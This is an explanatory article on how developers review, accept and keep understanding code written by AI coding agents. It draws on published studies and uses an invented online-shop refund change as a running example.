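The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires the person who submits AI-generated code to review all of it, add their own "Signed-off-by" line and take full responsibility. Contributors use this line to certify that they may legally submit the code, and AI agents are forbidden to add it. The line identifies someone to ask about the code, but it can't guarantee that they understood it.

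### Returning or discarding

Returning a change makes sense when the developer can state the fault precisely. If the fault is in the design, such as storing balances in whole euros, starting again may be quicker, especially since repeated correction often failed in Feng and colleagues' experiment.

Discarding an agent's work is also easier than discarding a colleague's, because nobody has spent a week on it. A developer who would feel obliged to fix a colleague's clumsy date clean-up can delete an agent's version and ask for another when someone needs it.

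Projects reject agents' pull requests for many reasons besides faulty code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests and found a visible technical failure in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for other reasons, and the rest had too little evidence to determine the reason. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejections and attributed 22% to the code and 31% to problems with the pull request as a whole, such as its replacement by a newer one. The largest group had received no meaningful attention from a person.

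In the sample for *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), 67.9% of rejected pull requests had no clear feedback from a reviewer. Rejecting a change without comment saves a maintainer time when the work is unwanted, but if the developer wants a revised version, the agent would have to guess what to fix. In the same sample, excessive size was one of seven rejection reasons that appeared only for agents' changes and not for people's.

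### What developers keep

SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions from Baumann and colleagues, is the best source on what developers do, as opposed to what they say. The September 2026 version holds almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories, whose developers chose to share their logs. It compares three ways of working. In human-only sessions, the person wrote all the code saved to the project and used the agent for other help, such as explaining code. In collaborative sessions, the person and the agent each wrote some of the saved code. In what Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding, the agent wrote more than 99% of it.

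| Measure | Human-only | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 25.0% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Agent-written code that developers kept | – | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Median AI cost per 100 saved lines | $1.33 | $0.92 | $2.71 |
| Median session time per 100 saved lines | 7.6 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes |
| New security warnings per 1,000 added lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

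Across collaborative and vibe-coding sessions, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the project. Developers left out another 29.8%, and agents replaced some of their own code. In the first release of SWE-chat, in April 2026, the share that ended up in the project was 44.3%, but the later version, which the 59.4% comes from, also covers many more projects and a different mix of agents.

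Even 59.4% is probably too high, because the public collection never receives logs from sessions whose work the developer abandoned entirely. Developers may also delete the agent's code and write something similar, which would bias the figure the other way. That seems to be uncommon, since in 92 of 100 deletions that the researchers checked by hand, the deleted code did not reappear in any form.

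In the sessions with Claude Code, developers objected to or interrupted the agent's work on 50.2% of their turns. About 46% were objections after the agent had finished, such as a correction or a report that something didn't work, and the rest were interruptions. The agent stopped to ask a question on only about 3% of turns. These totals are approximate because an AI model identified the objections, and its labels matched those of human judges on 79% of a test sample.

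Developers sometimes reject a change before the agent has written any code. Finishing a plan, just before starting work, makes up 0.1% of the agent's actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. Developers who stop the agent at that point are rejecting a plan, which takes much less reading than a diff.

Vibe coding's higher cost per line in the table comes partly from how the researchers calculated it. They divided the AI's cost by all the lines saved, including those a person wrote. In a collaborative session, the human's lines add no AI fees, so they lower the average. If agents wrote a third of the lines in a typical collaborative session, the cost per agent-written line would be about the same as in vibe coding. The time figures have a similar problem, because they omit any work the developer did before or after the session.

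The security comparison is more worrying. Vibe-coded changes introduced Semgrep warnings at 3.8 times the rate of human-only changes and 3.2 times the rate of collaborative ones. Semgrep searches code for patterns known to be risky, but not every match is a flaw an attacker could exploit, and a third of the new warnings came from a single rule about build settings. The three groups may also contain different kinds of projects. Even so, the gap is large, and a developer can run a tool like Semgrep on a change before accepting it.

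The 65.0% survival rate in vibe coding has at least two possible explanations. Agents may write more suitable code in those sessions, perhaps because the tasks are simpler or the developers describe them better. Alternatively, developers may check the code less closely and so find less to remove. Baumann and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations with their data. Vibe coders objected about as often as other users, so they were paying some attention, but a person can object to a broken button without reading the code. The higher rate of security warnings fits the second explanation better.

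A developer who accepted all 620 lines of the store-credit change unread, including the line that gives away money, would have a survival rate of 100%. One who kept only the 490 lines of the feature and its tests would have a rate of 79%. The second developer's agent would appear worse, even though that developer did a better job of reviewing the change.

### A decision for each part of the store-credit change

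| Part of the invented change | Lines | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature and its tests | 490 | Return with a failing refund test | The fault loses money, and the developer can describe it exactly |
| Date clean-up | 90 | Set aside | Nobody asked for it, and the invoices depend on that code |
| Library upgrade and settings | 40 | Review separately | It could affect the whole shop, and the team may need to undo it alone |

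The developer first moves the clean-up and the upgrade to separate branches, which are copies of the project where changes can be kept without affecting the main version. They also reinstall the old library and rerun the agent's feature tests. If the tests still pass, the feature probably doesn't need the upgrade.

They then return the feature with the test for the 100-euro jacket and this message: "A customer who pays 70 euros by card and 30 in credit must get 70 back on the card. In this test, the code refunds 100 to the card. Fix the refund without changing the test, and list any other code that treats the order total as the card payment."

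The developer could also reasonably correct the faulty line by hand in a minute. The main benefit of returning the change is the last request, because the agent may have made the same mistake elsewhere, for instance in the code that cancels an order before it ships.

When the new version arrives, the developer checks that the refund test is unchanged and passes, reruns the older tests, and reads what the agent changed. The shop still has no rule for partial returns, so the developer can have it send those to staff until there is one, rather than delay the whole feature. If the developer can now explain how the shop divides a refund and is willing to fix the code later, they can accept the feature. In the pull request, they state the refund rule and say that they wrote the test from it, so that a teammate knows whom to ask.

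The clean-up stays on its branch until someone who works on the invoices has time to review it. If nobody wants it, the developer can delete it, since an agent could redo it in minutes.

The developer puts the upgrade in its own pull request, then reads the library's release notes, runs all the shop's tests and makes a test card payment. If the upgrade is worth having, they release it on a different day from the store credit feature. Then, if payments start to fail, the team will know which to undo first.

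## What people check in practice, and what misleads them

The developer in the invented example compared the file list with the request, read the refund code next to the checkout code and returned a test order. Many developers check less than this, and they don't always describe their checking accurately.

### What developers say they check

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh who regularly use AI coding tools, most of them software engineers. A quarter said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Another 44.8% said they read it but expect to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% said they skim it or run it straight away. The most common check was running the code and looking at the output (73.3%), followed by tracing the logic in their heads (66.4%). Only 26.7% used unit tests, which are automated tests of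 small pieces of code, and 20.7% asked a colleague to review the code.

Nearly all respondents (99.1%) said they had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. This figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, since most programmers could probably say the same about their colleagues' code. Respondents who said they read code carefully reported fewer such bugs (correlation −0.53) and were less likely to say they accept code because it "looks right" (−0.68). But the same people answered all these questions, so those who think of themselves as careful may have given the careful answer each time.

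Records of developers' prompts to an agent are less prone to this problem. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), another version of Kumar and colleagues' paper on 19 Microsoft developers, sorted participants' prompts by purpose. Half were requests for code changes, 27% were questions about the existing code, 16% were requests to run tests, and 11% were questions about changes the agent had made. Developers can read a diff without sending a prompt, so these figures leave out much of their checking. Still, participants asked about the existing code more than twice as often as they asked about the agent's changes.

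### How programmers look at a diff

In the vibe-coding videos that Sarkar and Drosos analysed, experienced programmers rarely read new code line by line. They jumped from point to point, which the researchers call "impressionistic scanning". They judged the size of a change by the amount of red and green on the screen. They looked for the function calls and names they expected, read the model's comments, and slowed down when something stood out. One programmer accepted many edits within two seconds because they looked like what he had asked for.

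Programmers also scanned the code to note the names and structure the model had chosen, so that they could judge its next diff quickly. One said that reviewing changes helped him stay in control. The study recorded how people looked at code but not how many faults they missed, so it can't show how well scanning works.

*Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 20 vibe-coding videos, including seven recorded coding sessions totalling about 16 hours, and found a wider range of behaviour. Three of the seven coders never read the code or the diffs. One of these three, who had no formal training in programming, didn't open a file in nearly five hours and at one point sent 31 prompts in a row that contained only error messages, hoping the agent would eventually fix the problem. At the other extreme, a professional inspected the results of 28 of 54 prompts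 and rejected five changes.

Five of the seven accepted every change, but two of those five did read code. A high acceptance rate is poor evidence that someone isn't checking. Some people accept an imperfect change and then correct it by hand.

What people say on camera can also mislead. One coder said they would accept everything "without even reading", but Chou and colleagues recorded them reading code and rejecting a change during the session. A programmer in Sarkar and Drosos's study described vibe coding as not really digging into the code, but reviewed it throughout. Both were performing for an audience that had come to see vibe coding, so they had a reason to sound careless, while people answering a survey about their professional work have the opposite incentive.

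Latif and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by watching 14 developers build a small web application with their own tools. Three read every generated file before running anything, while two checked almost entirely by looking at what the application showed on screen. Partway through, the researchers asked each developer to explain, fix or change a specific part of the application. Three of the 14 couldn't find the relevant code, including the two who had relied on the screen.

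### Why faulty code can look right

A quick scan works best when a mistake looks unusual, and the refund fault looks ordinary. The faulty line, `refund_to_card(order.total)`, calls the right function in the right file, and `order.total` is a plausible amount to refund. A programmer scanning for familiar names would see nothing wrong.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites several studies in which people judged code by its readability, its plausibility or its passing tests rather than its correctness. These qualities often accompany correct code, but they are weaker evidence of correctness when a model wrote the code, because models can produce tidy, well-named code whether or not it does what the task requires.

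A working demonstration can be just as misleading. Participants in Latif and colleagues' study described faults that a demonstration had not revealed. In one case, two halves of an application had started using different formats for the data they exchanged. In another, a fix had disabled the checks on user input without warning. An agent had also installed outdated packages. None of these faults caused a crash, so a developer who only tried the main feature would have seen nothing wrong.

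The way an agent describes a change can make a developer check it less, as in the experiments on explanations and over-trust. One survey respondent wrote that "the confident tone did the reviewing for me" after merging a change they had only skimmed. The model had described the change confidently and neatly listed the special cases it claimed to handle.

Reluctance to waste tokens can lead people to accept code they don't trust. One of the observed developers kept output they doubted for this reason and planned to fix any bugs later. The tokens already used are gone whether or not the developer keeps the code, so it is more useful to compare the time and tokens needed to repair it with those needed for a new attempt. A warning that the code might be faulty wouldn't have helped this developer, who already suspected it was.

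### What review records show

The 16% of agents' pull requests with a recorded human review may seem alarmingly low, but Duma and colleagues also compared pull requests by agents and by people within the same projects:

| Same projects | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Review involving a person | 30.1% | 30.8% |
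| Review by people only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Human comments that gave instructions to an AI agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

The first three percentages are shares of all pull requests in that column, and the last is a share of the comments people wrote. In these projects, people were about equally likely to take part in reviewing either kind of change, so a lack of recorded human review is not unique to agents' work.

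When people took part in a review, they left an average of about 1.4 comments on an agent's change and 2.4 on a person's, not counting instructions to agents or to automated services. These counts are a rough measure of scrutiny because they include short remarks such as "thanks" and exclude instructions to agents, which can also be a sign of careful checking. Somebody who writes "fix the refund total", for example, has presumably noticed that it is wrong. The comparison also did not account for the size or difficulty of the changes.

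In another repository study, *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's, with similar review times. Projects merged most of both kinds without revision. But in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

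*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that studies using the same collection of pull requests can reach opposite conclusions about how large agents' changes are, how often projects accept them and how much effort they take to review. The results depend on which agents and projects the researchers include. These records can't show how carefully people read the code, since reading often leaves no trace.

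### Whether an AI label changes the review

A provenance label identifies code as written by a person or an AI. Researchers can test its effect on reviewers by changing or withholding the label while keeping the code the same.

One of the earlier experiments, *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), had 28 participants work with short pieces of code in a laboratory. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the participants who knew an AI had written the code searched and verified more, which gave them more evidence to use in repairs, but they also had a higher mental workload. It also points out that labelling code as AI-written neither checks the code nor shows that it is faulty.

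*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) tested a different situation with 385 developers. On sites such as GitHub, someone can respond to a reviewer's comment by suggesting a small code replacement, which others can accept or reject with a single action. Rahman and colleagues report that labelling these revisions as human or AI had no statistically supported effect on whether developers accepted them. Developers reportedly accepted more wrong revisions when the code was more complex.

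For *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) recruited 111 master's students and 14 professionals, and analysed answers from 93 of them. Each participant saw four real security flaws, each with two AI-generated patches that had passed the relevant tests. They chose the better patch and explained why. The researchers then falsely told them that a person had written one of the two patches and an AI the other, and let them choose again. Depending on the participant's group, the "human" label went to either the patch they had chosen or the one they had rejected.

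Participants showed some tendency to switch to a patch they believed a person had written, and some said this was why they switched. Most ignored the authorship label. The experiment didn't measure which patch was better, so it can't show whether switching led to worse choices, but a switch made only because of the label had no basis in the code.

When participants explained their first choices, 45% mentioned security and 36% mentioned how easy the patch was to understand. The odds that a participant would choose a patch were about 2.5 times as high if they rated their understanding of its fix one point higher on a five-point scale. This held after the researchers accounted for how fully the participant believed each patch removed the flaw. A clearly written patch may therefore have an advantage over an equally secure one that is harder to follow.

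The three experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Knowing that an AI wrote some code can make a person check it for longer without changing their verdict. A label can also influence the choice between two patches that both look good without being enough to make someone reject a sound one. Iannone and colleagues revealed the label and immediately asked participants to reconsider, which drew attention to it and may have made it more influential than a small note on a pull request would be. Singh and colleagues' experiment did not support an effect, but that does not prove that labels have no effect on such decisions. Rahman and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment that found a small difference in acceptance when changes were labelled as machine-written.

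All of these tasks were much smaller than reviewing a multi-file edit. A reviewer who receives an inline revision already knows what problem it should solve and can see all of it at once. Iannone and colleagues showed their two patches side by side as screenshots. Nobody had to notice a conflict between files, such as a line in a refund file that conflicts with a calculation in a checkout file.

A label would also be of little use to the developer in the store-credit example, who already knows that an agent wrote the change. It might be news to a teammate, but it would apply equally to all 620 lines. The reported effect of complexity may be more relevant to large changes. If it holds for them too, splitting a change into simpler parts would help reviewers more than labelling it.

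### What experience changes

In Latif and colleagues' survey, between 9.7% and 12.9% of respondents in each group with up to seven years of programming experience said they read every line. This rose to 50.0% among those with 8 to 15 years and 53.3% among those with more. Only 41 respondents had eight years or more, so the exact point where the share jumps may be due to chance, but the difference is large.

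Senior developers may read more because reviewing other people's code is a bigger part of their job, or because they have had to repair more failures. They may also report reading more because they are more aware of what a senior developer is supposed to say. Having learned to program before AI tools existed is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because most people with four to seven years of experience also started before these tools were common.

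Experience also affects how much a person learns from a quick look. One programmer in Sarkar and Drosos's study glanced at some drawing code and suspected that the model was building from scratch what an existing library could do. Another realised that a related file might need a change that the tool hadn't suggested. Programmers can notice a missing edit only if they know the project well enough to expect it.

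Knowledge of one kind of software doesn't always carry over to another. Three coders in Chou and colleagues' recorded sessions never read code. One of them was a professional programmer making a 3D game, who admitted to not knowing enough about game engines to instruct the AI properly.

Latif and colleagues argue that the developers they observed understood the code they had written or deliberately read, whatever their seniority. One junior developer's experience supports this: he or she had written the critical code and went straight to the right file. But the three people who couldn't find their code were all among the study's five juniors. With only 14 participants, the researchers can't separate the effect of reading the code from that of experience, and the two probably reinforce each other.

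In the survey about changes that had already passed CI, Rahman and colleagues found no evidence that more experienced code reviewers marked AI-generated changes down more than others did (correlation 0.05). Together with Latif and colleagues' results, this suggests that experience affects how people check changes more than it affects their general attitude to AI, though the two surveys asked different people different questions.

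### Checking without reading code

People who can't read code often ask the AI to judge its own work. The coder who never opened a file asked questions such as "Is this error important?", and had no independent way to assess the answers. But a person needs no programming knowledge to work out what the software should do and compare that with what it does. In the invented shop, they could make these checks with practice money:

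| Check | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the right result first | Return a 100-euro order paid with 30 euros in credit, and expect 70 on the card and 30 in credit | Situations nobody thinks to try |
| Look at a separate record | Read the refund amount in the payment company's test account, not just on the shop's screen | Faults that don't affect payments |
| Retry old features | Return an order paid only by card, then open an old invoice to see if the date is right | Features the person has forgotten |
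| Try awkward combinations | Use more credit than the order costs, or spend the same credit in two browser windows at once | Faults that appear only occasionally |
| Question the file list | Ask why a change to payments needed two date files | Unrequested edits inside expected files |

The first check alone would expose the refund fault if the person wrote down the 70 euros before looking at the result. The professional who inspected 28 prompts in Chou and colleagues' study used something like the fourth check, trying different combinations of the on-screen options after adding a feature. Several people in the videos saved working versions of their projects so they could go back if a later change broke something.

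Someone who finds a fault this way may still be unable to judge the repair. The coder who never opened a file ran into a race condition, in which two actions happen at nearly the same time and interfere with each other, and suggested adding delays before the program saved its data. A delay can make the collision rarer without preventing it. The usual solution is a lock, which makes one action wait until the other has finished. If two customers' orders stopped colliding after a delay was added, the shop's owner might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

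Some faults are nearly invisible to people using the software. An online shop that has stopped checking what customers type in, or that uses a library with a known security flaw, will look normal to honest customers. Plain-language explanations don't help enough, since the non-programmers in Virk and Liu's study missed many serious flaws even when the explanations were accurate. One vibe coder in Chou and colleagues' study consulted professional developers about security. Anyone who can't read code should do the same before releasing software that handles other people's money or personal data, but a game or a private to-do list may need only the checks in the table.

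### The cost of trusting too little

Rejecting an agent's work has risks too. If a reviewer rejects a correct security patch, the flaw stays open, and a handwritten replacement may have its own bugs. Under-trust is also harder to notice than over-trust, because rejecting a good change doesn't cause an incident to investigate.

There is some direct evidence that people reject good AI-written work. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers misjudged 26% of the correct assertions they saw. In Iannone and colleagues' experiment, some participants judged a patch better on its merits, then rejected it after hearing that an AI had written it.

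Low acceptance rates alone are weaker evidence of prejudice against AI. Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. Prejudice may explain some of that gap, but the adopted AI suggestions were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than the adopted human ones, so developers may often have had good reason to reject AI suggestions. The same two explanations could apply to the seven-point gap in acceptance that Watanabe and colleagues found.

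Doing a job by hand isn't always a sign of under-trust either. Latif and colleagues observed one developer who made small fixes by hand because explaining them to the agent would have taken as long. Another set up new projects by hand because the agent sometimes chose outdated packages or versions that didn't exist. That caution seems sensible, because setting up a project takes little time and the wrong package can cause trouble much later.

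Rahman and colleagues, whose respondents reported stricter standards for AI-generated changes, warn against requiring extra checks for every such change regardless of the evidence already supplied. Such a rule could waste reviewers' effort and put well-tested work at a disadvantage. It could also make reviews less effective. If the developer in the invented example spread an hour evenly over all 620 lines, the 80 lines of refund code would get less than eight minutes. The developer could instead set aside the 90 lines of date clean-up that nobody needs yet and rely on good tests for the simpler parts of the balance code. That could leave 20 minutes for the refund code and still let the developer finish in under an hour.

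## Keeping an understanding of the code after it is accepted

In the invented example, the team released store credit without a rule for partial returns, which staff handle by hand. Six months later, the shop wants to refund the right amounts automatically when a customer returns one of two items. Someone has to find the refund code, see that `order.total` includes the part paid with credit, and work out what else a change would affect. The developer who accepted the feature could explain it when they accepted it, but may since have forgotten the details or left the company.

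### Cognitive debt

Cognitive debt is the gap between how well people understand a program and how well they need to understand it for their work. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 blog posts, online discussions and similar sources by practitioners, uses a similar definition that covers both individuals and teams. The gap depends on the task. The developer in the example may understand the refund code well enough to approve it but not well enough to add partial returns.

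Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, uses the term only for teams, to mean the loss of their shared understanding of a program over time. No member has to understand everything, as long as the team knows enough to change the program safely. By this definition, it does little harm if one developer forgets how the refunds work, as long as a colleague can explain them. If that colleague leaves, the debt grows even though the code hasn't changed.

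Storey describes a team of students on an entrepreneurship course who got stuck in the eighth week. Simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places, and the students first blamed messy code. It turned out that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to work together. This is one teacher's account of one team, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often AI causes it.

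Developers have always used libraries and copied code that they didn't fully understand. Storey argues that AI lets this gap in understanding grow faster and makes it harder to notice, because the code works. Warning signs include changes with unexpected effects, developers who avoid touching part of the program, and new colleagues who take a long time to become productive.

Sometimes the debt is worth taking on. Storey thinks the students were right to prioritize getting quick feedback on their ideas. A team that discards a prototype may also never have to work on it again.

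### What people know about code they generated

Writing code by hand forces a person to think about it, so developers may know less about code that an AI wrote for them. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested this with 35 students, university staff and professional developers. Each participant wrote one small Java program by hand, produced a second with an AI chat tool, and only read the description of a third.

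The researchers then planted errors in the code, such as a minus sign in place of a plus or a reversed condition. They put four in each of a participant's own programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants, who had not known about this test in advance, searched for the errors without AI.

| Measure | Handwritten code | AI-generated code | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
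| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Adjusted time per error found | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |
| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Found errors that participants put down to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

The adjusted times account for the task, the order and the participants' experience. The difference between handwritten and generated code was statistically significant, though only just (p = 0.043). Times for generated code were still much closer to those for handwritten code than to those for unseen code, so people seem to learn a fair amount from prompting an AI and checking its answers.

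Programming took an average of 14.5 minutes with the AI and 24.7 minutes without it, and the later search for errors took only half a minute longer with it. But participants missed a fifth of the errors in generated code, compared with about a ninth in their own. In a real project, a missed error could easily take up more time than the ten minutes saved.

Participants did not always notice a difference in their understanding. Of the 33 who rated their understanding, 18 gave the same score for their handwritten and generated code, 12 gave a higher score for the handwritten code and three for the generated code. In later interviews, all of them agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own. By then, the researchers had told them what the study was about, which may have encouraged that answer.

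The tasks in the experiment were far smaller than a multi-file edit. Each required a single method, a named block of code like the functions described earlier, and participants searched for the errors in the same session. They also used a fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode turned off. On one of the three tasks, the model's first attempt failed in all ten of the researchers' trials. Participants who had to correct the model's code probably got to know it better than they would have known a stronger model's code. But a stronger model might write code closer to what they expected, which would be easier to follow.

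In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game, a variation on tic-tac-toe. Half the students used an agent that edited files directly, and the rest used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Agent users met more of the game's requirements and finished sooner. Afterwards, the students answered questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions.

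| What the question asked | Agent users | Chatbot users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which names appear in your code? | 0.701 | 0.793 | −0.093 |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 0.593 | 0.960 | −0.367 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 0.630 | 0.860 | −0.230 |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 0.741 | 0.750 | −0.009 |

Scores run from 0 to 1. The largest gap was in recognising their own code. The gap in knowing what code is for is more worrying, because a developer can repair a program without remembering its exact wording. There was almost no gap on the last type of question, which is closest to what someone needs to know before changing a program. Chatbot users found those questions harder than any of the others, so Balepur and colleagues' suggestion that they may have been too easy seems unlikely.

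The students then had to add features to their games, this time all using the limited chatbot. The students who had used the agent did about as well as the others. In the researchers' statistical model, their better starting code was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points on this task and their weaker understanding with a loss of about 20, so the two nearly cancelled out. This doesn't prove that understanding caused the difference, but it suggests that a good first version can hide a loss of understanding for a while.

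### Explaining the choices in the code

A developer who can find an error may still be unable to say why the code works as it does. Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, in *More Code, Less Understanding?*, tested this with 69 people: 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers. Each person did one task with AI tools and one without, and had up to 75 minutes per task. They then answered AI-written questions about their code. While answering, they could look at the code but not use AI or the web.

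Participants completed much more of the work with AI, scoring a median of 84 out of 100 compared with 35 without it, but their median share of correct answers fell from 100% to 87.5%. The odds of a correct answer were 0.58 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.91), which means the probability was about six percentage points lower.

The loss appeared to be greater for open questions (odds ratio 0.45) than for questions about where the code did something (0.61). The open questions required participants to describe a function, predict the effect of a change, or explain a choice, such as why they had compared dates in a particular way. Only the result for open questions was statistically significant, but the two confidence intervals overlap a great deal, so it is not certain that the loss was greater for open questions.

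Understanding fell furthest when students wrote a set of tests from scratch, the task where AI helped most. Median completeness rose from 42.5 to 100, while the median share of correct answers fell from 100% to 67%. Only about a dozen students did this task, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The drop is still a reason for caution, because developers often leave tests to an agent, and a team that doesn't know what its tests check may trust them too much.

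Among the professionals and researchers alone, the estimated loss was similar (odds ratio 0.55), but the confidence interval ran from 0.17 to 1.79, so the experiment can't show whether experienced developers lose understanding in the same way.

### How people use the AI

Developers also work with AI in different ways, and some of these ways seem to preserve much more understanding than others. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 developers used an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with an AI chat assistant. The AI group then averaged 50% on a quiz about the library and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). The AI group was not significantly faster.

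The gap was largest for questions about finding faults. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them on their own. The experiment measured what people learned about a library rather than what they knew about a particular program. A developer needs both to repair code that uses the library.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and identified six ways of working:

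| Way of using the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
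| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The differences are striking, but the groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or capable to begin with. Anthropic expects agents to affect learning more than the chat assistant in this study did, because agents leave the person with less to do.

Oertel and colleagues describe two other studies that found little or no loss of understanding. Qiao and colleagues had 15 people work on an existing program, and found that GitHub Copilot improved their performance but not their understanding. Alakmeh and colleagues studied 21 people and found no major difference in understanding with and without AI. But the participants who let the AI steer their work did well only while they had it, and struggled to explain the code or apply what they had learned. Studies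 this small could easily miss a moderate loss.

Martin-Lopez and colleagues cite a larger and more reassuring experiment, with 151 participants, in which developers modified code that other people had written with or without AI. It found no consistent sign that the AI-assisted code was harder to maintain. The experiment tested the code more than its author's understanding, but it is relevant to the many teams in which one person accepts a change and another repairs it.

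### Remedies and the evidence for them

Practitioners in Tavantzis and colleagues' review recommend keeping changes small enough to review, writing down design decisions, and requiring people to show they understand a change before it is merged. These recommendations come from experience, and there is little direct evidence that any of them prevents cognitive debt.

Developers who want more control often prefer incremental edits, and seven of the people Oertel and colleagues interviewed had started generating less code at once because they understood generated code less well. Balepur and colleagues' results offer some indirect support for working in smaller pieces. Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 0.777 on the questions about their code, compared with 0.615 for those who let changes through automatically. However, the groups had only seven and six students respectively,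 and the file-by-file group had also scored higher on a web development test beforehand. That group still had a lower average than the chatbot users. None of these experiments compared what people remembered after one large change with what they remembered after several small ones.

**Repeated checking.** In Qiao and colleagues' study, people who frequently checked their work as they went tended to understand the program better, but in Shen and Tamkin's study, those who repeatedly asked the AI to check or fix their code scored worst. So it may matter who does the checking. A developer who works out that the card should get back 70 euros, then runs the refund to see if it does, has to think about the refund rule, while one who asks the agent whether refunds work does not.

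People don't automatically spend the time they save with AI on understanding the code. In Oertel and colleagues' study, participants did about as much checking with AI as without it, and ten of them admitted to checking the generated code only superficially.

**Writing down the reasons.** Storey uses the term "intent debt" for missing records of a program's goals, limits and design reasons. Code shows what a program does, but often not why, or which alternatives the team rejected. For the invented store-credit feature, a useful record might be four lines long:

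```
Decision: order.total includes the part paid with credit.
Reason:   invoices must show the full price of the order.
Rejected: storing only the card payment as the total.
Rule:     refunds return money to where it came from.
```

The person adding partial returns would learn from this that they can't treat the total as the card payment. Storey advises recording the reasons for a decision when the team makes it, because they may be impossible to recover later. *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, a Research-Driven Engineering Leadership newsletter on Martin-Lopez and colleagues' experiment, suggests putting the reasons in the pull request.

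The argument for such records is strong, because even a skilled reader of code can't recover a reason that nobody wrote down. But the records don't guarantee that anyone on the team understands the program. An agent could write the four lines above in a second, and Storey warns that AI-written documentation can make a team appear to understand the program, which makes the debt harder to detect. The developer should at least confirm that the stated reason is the real one.

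Before a change is merged, a team can require the person submitting it to explain it to a colleague. Storey also recommends walkthroughs in which developers explain code they did not write, so that more than one person understands it.

Research on memory suggests that expecting to be questioned may itself help. Oertel and colleagues cite three experiments, each with 172 people, in which participants who relied on an outside aid did worse on a surprise memory test. The effect nearly disappeared when participants knew about the test beforehand. But Shen and Tamkin's participants knew a quiz was coming, and the AI group still scored much lower. Shen and Tamkin had told participants to work as fast as possible, so a team that demands explanations without allowing time for them may get the same result.

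It is probably also better for the developer to explain the code than to have the agent explain it. The two people in Shen and Tamkin's study who questioned the AI about its code did very well. But in Balepur and colleagues' study, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 0.635, lower than those who pasted in the requirements (0.654). Neither result is reliable with so few people. By asking a question such as "What happens if the customer returns only one item?", a colleague can at least find out whether the developer can answer without help.

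These remedies take time, so a team has to decide which code it needs to understand. Eleven of Oertel and colleagues' participants were more willing to hand over code that was simple, unimportant or easy to check. In the shop, the team could spend half an hour explaining the refunds and very little time on the layout of the page that shows a customer's balance.

### If agents also maintain the code

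One student in Balepur and colleagues' study asked why anyone should learn to write code that an AI can produce for them. If an agent can also explain the code, find its faults and repair them, a developer may not need to remember how each line works. Martin-Lopez and colleagues accept that future teams may leave more of this work to agents. Developers who score lower on their study's questions might then be no less effective.

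The experiments above can't settle this, because they removed or limited the AI before testing what people knew. That is a sensible way to measure understanding, but most developers who have to repair a program will have an agent to help them. The models used were also much weaker than current ones.

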